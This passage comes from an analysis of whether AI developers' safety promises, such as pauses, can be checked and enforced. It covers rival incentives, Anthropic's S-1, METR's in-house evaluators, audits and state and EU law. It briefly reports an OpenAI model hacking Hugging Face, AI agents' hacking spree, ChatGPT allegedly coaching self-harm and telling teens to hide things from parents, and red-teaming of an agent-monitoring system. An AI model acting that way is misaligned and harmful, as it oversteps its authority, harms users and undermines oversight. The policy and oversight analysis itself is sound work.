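C depends heavily on how far the developer is ahead of its nearest rival. A developer two years ahead can wait three months and lose some revenue, but one a few weeks ahead may lose its lead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that races, and mutual restraint can last. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

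In the middle range, a small difference in profit can prevent a pause. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. The difference is about 1.5%, and the leader races, even though firms in this range would earn more if both held back. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The firms in these examples care about disaster only because of its effect on their profits, so a developer that also cared about harm to the public would hold back more readily.

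People in a laboratory reacted to rivals similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps but increased their risk of a setback. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers found the pattern in players' choices only after both preregistered hypotheses had failed, so it needs a fresh test. A company's board may also behave differently from volunteers playing a game.

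Rivals also affect R. If every competitor has already gone ahead, a developer that does the same can say it had no choice, and customers who disapprove can't switch to a company that kept its word.

### Investors, staff and customers

A developer that spends heavily in advance has more to lose by stopping. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, lets outsiders see these pressures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. If a pause cut its revenue, Anthropic would still owe that money. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, so a pause in that work would threaten its core business plan.

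A share listing can make a company less willing to talk about such sacrifices. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the shares. If so, Anthropic has a financial reason to reassure them that it will keep going, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing does play down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

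But a listing can also raise L. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that a company describes its risks in a prospectus under legal liability, so candour and silence both become riskier. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Legal liability gives the company a reason to describe the danger accurately, but doesn't oblige it to pause.

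The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps as its valuation rose, and removed the pause commitment the same month it raised $30 billion. The timing fits commercial pressure, but it can't show that money caused the change, because models and rivals were also advancing at the time.

Shareholders have less influence if they can't outvote the founders. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes issuing two classes of shares as one way for founders to keep voting control while holding a smaller financial stake, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares. This lets them pause over investors' objections, although the pause would cost the company just as much.

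Staff often learn of a broken promise before outsiders do, so q is higher for them, and R includes the loss of those who leave over it. When OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that it would otherwise have lost even more researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. Such departures can weaken the next promise, because losing the employees who care most about safety leaves fewer people inside to press for a pause. Those who stay may hold shares, which gives them some of the same interests as investors.

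Customers who value safety raise R if they would leave after a broken promise. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* says that banks, law firms, hospitals and defence customers choose Anthropic partly for its governance and its published safety research. This is weak evidence, because InterCapital is an investment firm presenting a company that is about to sell shares. InterCapital also says that business customers who switch to Claude most often cite its reasoning and its ability to handle long documents. The same customer might leave over a scandal or because a pause had delayed a better model.

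*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always work against safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Customers' wish for a reliable product may be enough to make a developer keep an ordinary promise to test its systems. A promise of a long pause is much harder to keep, because the pause also delays the product.

### Promises that depend on a rival

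A developer can promise to pause unconditionally, or to pause if its rival does. The game below illustrates the difference. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause. The payoffs are invented and leave out whatever a developer would lose by breaking a promise. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 7, 7 | 1, 8 |
| **A goes ahead** | 8, 1 | 6, 6 |

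Without promises, A and B each do better by going ahead, whatever the other does. They end up with 6 each, although they would get 7 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose only A promises to pause, unconditionally, and B goes ahead. The left side of the rule again totals 2, as it did at the starting point. Pausing would give A 1 instead of 6, so C is 5, which is more than 2, and A breaks its promise. A large enough penalty would make A keep it, but A would then get 1 while B got 8, and the minister would have got only one of the two developers to pause.

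"We will pause if B pauses" is much easier to keep. The promise falls due only if B pauses, and C is then 1 (8 minus 7), so a total of 2 is enough. If both developers make this promise, neither gains by breaking it once both have paused.

A and B still have to coordinate on pausing. If they choose at the same moment, pausing gives A 7 if B also pauses, but only 1 if B doesn't. Going ahead gives A 6 either way, because breaking its word when B pauses takes 2 off A's payoff of 8. So A should pause only if it is at least five-sixths (about 83%) sure that B will too. Schelling noticed that taking turns makes this easier. If A can pause first and B can see it, only B needs to make a promise that A can trust.

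Talk alone may not produce that much confidence. A developer with no conscience and no reputation to lose would make the same conditional promise, wait for its rival to stop, and then go ahead to collect 8. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar game, in which two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but each is safer hunting rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a hunter's promise to hunt stag is not credible, because he would want the other to believe it even if he planned to hunt rabbits. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

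For a minister, the drawback of a conditional promise is that it covers fewer situations. If both developers go ahead, neither has broken its promise, but the minister doesn't get a pause. Each developer must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is why hidden internal models matter so much in Fudenberg and Koh's results. Anthropic's July 2026 commitment to delay only while it has a significant lead is similarly conditional, because it applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting.

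Industry leaders' recent statements fit the game quite well, since a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go ahead if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone, apart from accepting evaluators inside the company.

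### Leaders who act from conviction

Some of the people who run AI companies have warned about the dangers of AI for years, and they might pause because they think it is right. The rule includes this motive as m, so it does not assume that they act only out of self-interest. If m is 5, the developer in the example pauses even if nobody would ever find out. If m is 4, the existing threat to its reputation is just enough to make it pause.

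Outsiders can't observe m. A developer that cares little about its promises has every reason to say that it cares a lot. Keeping inexpensive promises doesn't show how much it cares either, because a developer with m = 1 would also publish the report that cost 1.5. Conduct can reveal more when the promise was expensive to keep and few people were watching, but pause commitments have rarely been tested under those conditions.

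A leader's convictions can also be a reason to break a promise. A leader who shares Anthropic's worry about pausing alone will see the promised pause as harmful, which may make m negative. If m = −2, the developer in the example breaks its promise even with better detection and the legal penalty, because the total is only 2.5. Such a leader may be just as sincere about the dangers of AI as one who would pause.

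A minister who can't tell whether m is 4 or −2 could reasonably set it at zero and check whether the other terms are enough. In the example they total 4.5 against a cost of 5, so the legal penalty would have to rise from 3 to about 3.6 to make up the difference.

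## What outsiders can check

The chance that others will notice a broken promise and be able to prove it (q in the rule for predicting performance) depends on how the developer words the promise, whom it allows to inspect it, and what those inspectors may publish.

In 2020, 59 authors led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, considered how to raise that chance in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that ethical principles were not enough and that developers should make verifiable claims, precise enough to be tested against evidence. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and exact measurement of the computing power a project uses.

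### Five conditions

Outsiders can check a promise if it names a specific action and a date, if the evidence would look different had the developer done nothing, and if someone has access to that evidence and is free to publish what it shows.

Evidence helps outsiders judge whether a developer has kept a promise only if a developer that broke it would be less likely to produce the same evidence. Suppose a developer promises a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the promise. The developer then publishes some good safety papers. If a developer that kept the promise would publish such papers 90% of the time, and one that broke it 80% of the time, the papers raise the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 53%. An auditor's confirmation would be much stronger evidence. If 90% of developers that kept the promise could get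 that confirmation, but only 5% of those that broke it could, the estimate would rise to 95%.

The table grades some common promises on the five conditions.

| Promise | Definite action? | Date? | Would the evidence differ? | Who has access? | Free to publish? | Checking is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every six months | Yes | Yes | Yes, the report would be missing | Anyone | Yes | Easy |
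| Answer people who report flaws | Yes | Rarely | Yes, they would get no answer | Anyone who sends a report | Yes | Easy |
| Let a government institute test each model before release | Fairly | Release day | Yes, but mostly out of public view | The institute | Depends on the agreement | Moderate |
| Spend a share of computing power on safety | Only if the developer defines both the total and "safety" | Sometimes | Only in internal records | Staff, or an auditor | Rarely | Hard |
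| Pause an internal training run | Only if the developer says which run | When the condition arises | Only in internal records | Staff, or an evaluator inside | Within limits | Hard |

The two promises that are hardest to check also require a developer to give up a lot, so it has the strongest reason to break its word where others are least likely to notice. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. Nobody could confirm that by watching a data centre, because the same chips can serve customers or train another model.

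Outsiders can only partly check government testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI testing institute. In a written answer on 3 December, a minister said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both can be true, because testing is voluntary and the minister didn't say which models the institute tests. Anyone relying on these tests should ask whether the particular model was tested.

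### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over those four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

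That looks like a broken promise, but the wording makes it hard to prove. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips for four years (an invented figure). Twenty percent of those 400,000 chip-years is 80,000. OpenAI could keep its promise by giving the team 20,000 chips for all four years, or none for three years and 80,000 in the fourth. A team with 2,000 chips in May 2024 would have far less than an even share, but OpenAI could still make up the difference by July 2027. The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's chips as the company grows. If OpenAI later had a million chips, 20,000 would be only 2% of them.

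It was also unclear what work counted toward the pledge. After five senators asked about it in the summer of 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, but "safety efforts" could include the filters that stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers, which OpenAI would need anyway to sell its products.

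The people who knew the figures had reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these agreements.

The insiders' accounts make it likely that the team received much less than an even share in its first ten months. They can't establish that OpenAI broke a four-year promise, because OpenAI never said how it would spread the computing power over the period. An auditor with access to the usage records could settle the matter by publishing a single percentage, if OpenAI first defined the total and which work counted. Brundage and his co-authors, several of them OpenAI employees, had recommended detailed measurement of computing power three years before the pledge.

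### A test that needed no access

In February 2024, a researcher tested a much simpler promise in a personal capacity. Sixteen companies had told the American or British government that outsiders could report security holes in their systems or flaws in their models, such as ways around a chatbot's restrictions. The researcher examined each company's procedure, sent in trial reports, and scored the company out of 20.

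| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 12 to 16 | Inflection (16), Meta (14), Anthropic (13), Cohere (12), OpenAI (12) |
| 5 to 9 | Salesforce (9), Adobe (6), Amazon (6), IBM (5), Palantir (5) |
| Under 5 | Scale AI (4), Stability AI (1) |

Twelve of the sixteen companies scored below 17, which a company could have earned just by listing an email address and answering messages. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so they were all able to receive messages when they wanted to. The companies did better on security holes, for which many already had a procedure, than on flaws in models.

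These scores are nearly three years old, reflect one person's marking scheme, and don't show whether anyone fixed the reported flaws. But unlike scores based on companies' own disclosures, they come partly from observing how companies responded to reports, and anyone could repeat the test with few resources.

### What developers report about themselves

For most other promises, outsiders start with the developer's publications, which some laws now require. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced when it dropped its pause commitment, are among the most detailed. Each must cover all of the company's publicly released models, as well as any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

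Outsiders can tell if six months pass without a report, but not if Anthropic has left out an internal model that it wrongly judged too harmless to include. The company may also redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the coverage of internal models but object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, writes that companies' claims across the industry about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A reader can therefore confirm that Anthropic published a report on time, but not whether its central claim, that the risk is low, is right. Cotra would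 rather have evaluators produce new evidence about the risk than test companies' current claims.

### When an outside reviewer must see the report

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if, for example, AI has helped double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

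Once a review begins, the terms are demanding. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they may criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the reviewer.

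METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and has sometimes disagreed with them. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was of little value because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

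These disagreements are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it is shown. But a reviewer still depends on the developer for most of its facts. During a review in 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers.

### Compliance reviews and audits

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer can find out whether at least 200 employees received the full Risk Report, or whether the board got its quarterly updates on complaints. The review doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could pass it even if its models became more dangerous. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

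*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines outside reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues expected these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to bring security risks and costs and possibly damage the company's reputation. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in things such as what the reviewer may see and how much the public learns.

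Brundage has since left OpenAI and founded an institute devoted to AI auditing. He and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes that auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against outside standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level matters for a pause commitment because an audit that ends in March can't show whether a training run started in April.

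According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He wanted them to verify, among other things, that it was keeping its safety commitments, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. Outsiders could easily check this promise, because METR could confirm it.

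EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is free to make its conclusions public, and by Anthropic's account the company has no power to block them. It can make METR take out sensitive details if they belong to categories fixed beforehand, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

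METR described a wider power to redact in its first assessment from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was missing. The work had begun in August, before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. The categories will protect readers only if Anthropic interprets them narrowly.

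METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, so this doesn't show that the company has reached the threshold for mandatory review. But a doubling is close enough to the threshold that whether a review is required depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

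Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't work through the reasoning themselves. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that had listed Britain's missing powers, asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

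Some critics think the arrangement was too weak from the start. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR once said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

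The objection about staff is weaker now, since METR's *Updates* reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, though people would notice and ask why.

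Evaluators inside a company can still find things that no reader of a report could. In October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. But the reports it published on Anthropic in November were mainly about risk and the pace of progress. They did not cover which commitments the company had kept, although checking this was the first task Amodei had given evaluators.

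### Employees who speak up

Staff can see what their company is doing without an invitation, and most of what the public knows about the 20% pledge came from them. Under its policy, Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer in charge of the policy. If a report about a serious safety risk proves correct, Anthropic must tell its board and "may" tell the public.

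The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise removes the obstacle OpenAI's staff faced in 2024, but doesn't mention ordinary duties of confidentiality. Employees may also know only their own part of the work. Someone on a safety team can tell that the team is short of chips without knowing how many the company has.

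### Secrets and costs

Developers object that evidence which lets outsiders check a promise may also help a rival or a thief. The objection is serious, particularly when the evidence includes details of how a company trains its models. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it called both incidents near-misses.

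The objection is much stronger against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a few people in confidence, which is all Byrne asked for in his second letter. Anthropic's policy already allows for this, since the company can give different sections of a Risk Report to different reviewers so that no outsider has all of it. An auditor can also publish a result without the data behind it. For example, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI used 20% of a defined total of computing power for alignment without revealing how many chips it had.

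When checking is confidential, however, the public must trust the checker. Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She adds that competitors find it hard to share safety methods privately, for legal and social reasons, and mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her case is strongest for evidence about safeguards, which other developers ought to copy, and weaker for the training secrets that Anthropic says it was protecting.

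Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic's staff also had to spend time on it, and the company said an earlier collaboration with METR needed significant scientific and engineering support. Even so, the expense is small compared with what Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing power. A small developer would find the expense harder to bear, and might do better to start with the minimalist kind of review that Homewood and colleagues describe.

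## What makes a promise enforceable

A promise is enforceable only if someone has the legal power to fine the developer for breaking it or order the developer to stop. An evaluator who finds a broken promise can publish the fact but can't do either. That legal power may come from a statute, a contract or the company's own charter. How enforceable the promise is depends on who holds the power, what they would have to prove, what the developer would lose, and whether the developer could avoid enforcement by rewriting the promise first.

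| Route | Who can enforce | What they must show | What the developer faces | Can it escape by amending its text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The developer broke its own published framework, or misled people about it | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, for future conduct |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | A breach of the Act's duties to publish, follow and report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Yes, for future conduct |
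| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer failed to assess and reduce serious risks | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on selling the model | No |
| Consumer-protection law | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, some private parties | A deceptive or unfair practice | Court orders, repayments, civil penalties | Not for what it has already said |
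| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Damages and penalties | Not for what it has already said |
| Contract or promissory estoppel | The other party, or someone who relied on a clear promise | A definite promise, and a breach | Usually compensation | Only if the promise allowed for changes |
| Company charter | Trustees, directors, large shareholders, sometimes officials | Depends on the charter | New directors, or a blocked release | With difficulty |

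### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that ignores its framework now risks a lawsuit as well as damage to its reputation, which was the only risk before 2026.

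California lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say. A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its security against theft and its use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set any threshold or require anyone to promise a pause. A company that promises only to "consider" delaying a release can comply without delaying it.

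Even firmer wording may leave room for dispute. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as "High" in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against such a model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Under SB 53, a court could settle such a dispute, but only the attorney general may sue.

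SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework, but excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. It has no such excuse for failing to comply, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework could still owe a penalty.

A developer can escape a promise much more easily by amending its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that had promised to delay a release until its filters worked could drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. An attorney general might argue that the published text still applied on Tuesday, and the statute doesn't specify which version governs until the new one is published. But if the developer publishes the change first, the old promise no longer binds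 it, and a minister who relied on that promise gets an explanation but has no remedy.

SB 53 makes some breaches easier to find. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, including how outsiders were involved, by the time it releases a model. If it redacts a document, it must keep the redacted information for five years. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who tell the attorney general that it has broken the law. The public sees much less about models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer sends summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

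The penalty is small. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' policies, thinks this does little to deter anyone. Early in 2026 Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a long breach might count once or many times.

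New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), whereas California generally allows 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A dedicated staff makes it more likely that someone will check whether a developer follows its framework.

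The European Union's AI Act is harder to escape, because its main duty doesn't depend on what the developer wrote. Since August 2025, a company offering a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in Europe has had to assess and reduce that risk. Most leading developers chose to meet this duty by signing the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which commits them to keep a safety framework and send any updates to the Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it meets the duty another way. A signatory can rewrite its framework, but it still breaks the Act if the new text leaves serious risks unaddressed.

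Europe's penalties are also much larger. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A fine of 3% of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest any of these laws comes to imposing a pause. But the order applies to the European market, so a developer could comply by withdrawing the model from Europe and go on using it elsewhere.

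### The text the law enforces

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its duties under the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the policy, it could answer that it is legally bound only by the framework.

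California could make two arguments in reply. First, SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description too. Second, SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so the attorney general could sue if Anthropic claimed to be following its policy when it wasn't. The second argument is stronger, but it would make Anthropic liable only for the misstatement, which the company could avoid by admitting that it had changed course.

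The legal duties are wider than the voluntary policy in at least one respect. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 revision of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A reader who wants to know what Anthropic must do therefore needs to consult both documents and check which one contains the promise in question.

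### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could cancel these state obligations even if developers left their promises unchanged. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026, as Gallagher describes them, would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent verification at the federal level. If these became law, anyone relying on SB 53 would again depend on the developers' goodwill.

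Proposals in Congress differ on what would replace the state laws. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill to override them for three years, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override the state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This duty could protect the public better than SB 53 does, because it would not depend on what a company itself had written.

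By mid-November Congress had not regulated AI, though Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, doubts the midterms will end the patchwork of state laws but thinks they could bring a federal standard. Quite different laws may therefore apply to a promise that falls due in two or three years.

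### Deceptive statements

Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to deceive the public, and officials used them against technology companies long before AI safety frameworks existed. They apply best to statements about the present. A developer that says it tests every model before release, but doesn't, has made a false statement. But if it sincerely says it will pause and later changes its mind, the original statement may have accurately described its plans at the time. A state would have a better case if the company kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it.

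Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, while the company calls it safe. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving them. These allegations concern a product already in use, so a win for the states would not establish that breaking a promise about future models is deceptive.

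The suits show that officials of both parties are willing to bring such cases. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the suing states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The sums can also be far larger than SB 53's penalties. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media that included stronger safety measures.

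California's investigation of OpenAI bears more directly on safety promises. The state opened it after an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also noted reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

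California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI stonewalled state investigations. A state could allege deception and nuisance without showing that OpenAI broke its own framework. If the courts accept such claims, a developer could not protect itself simply by promising little.

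On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint, brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges five unlawful practices, including building AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It cites the executives' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

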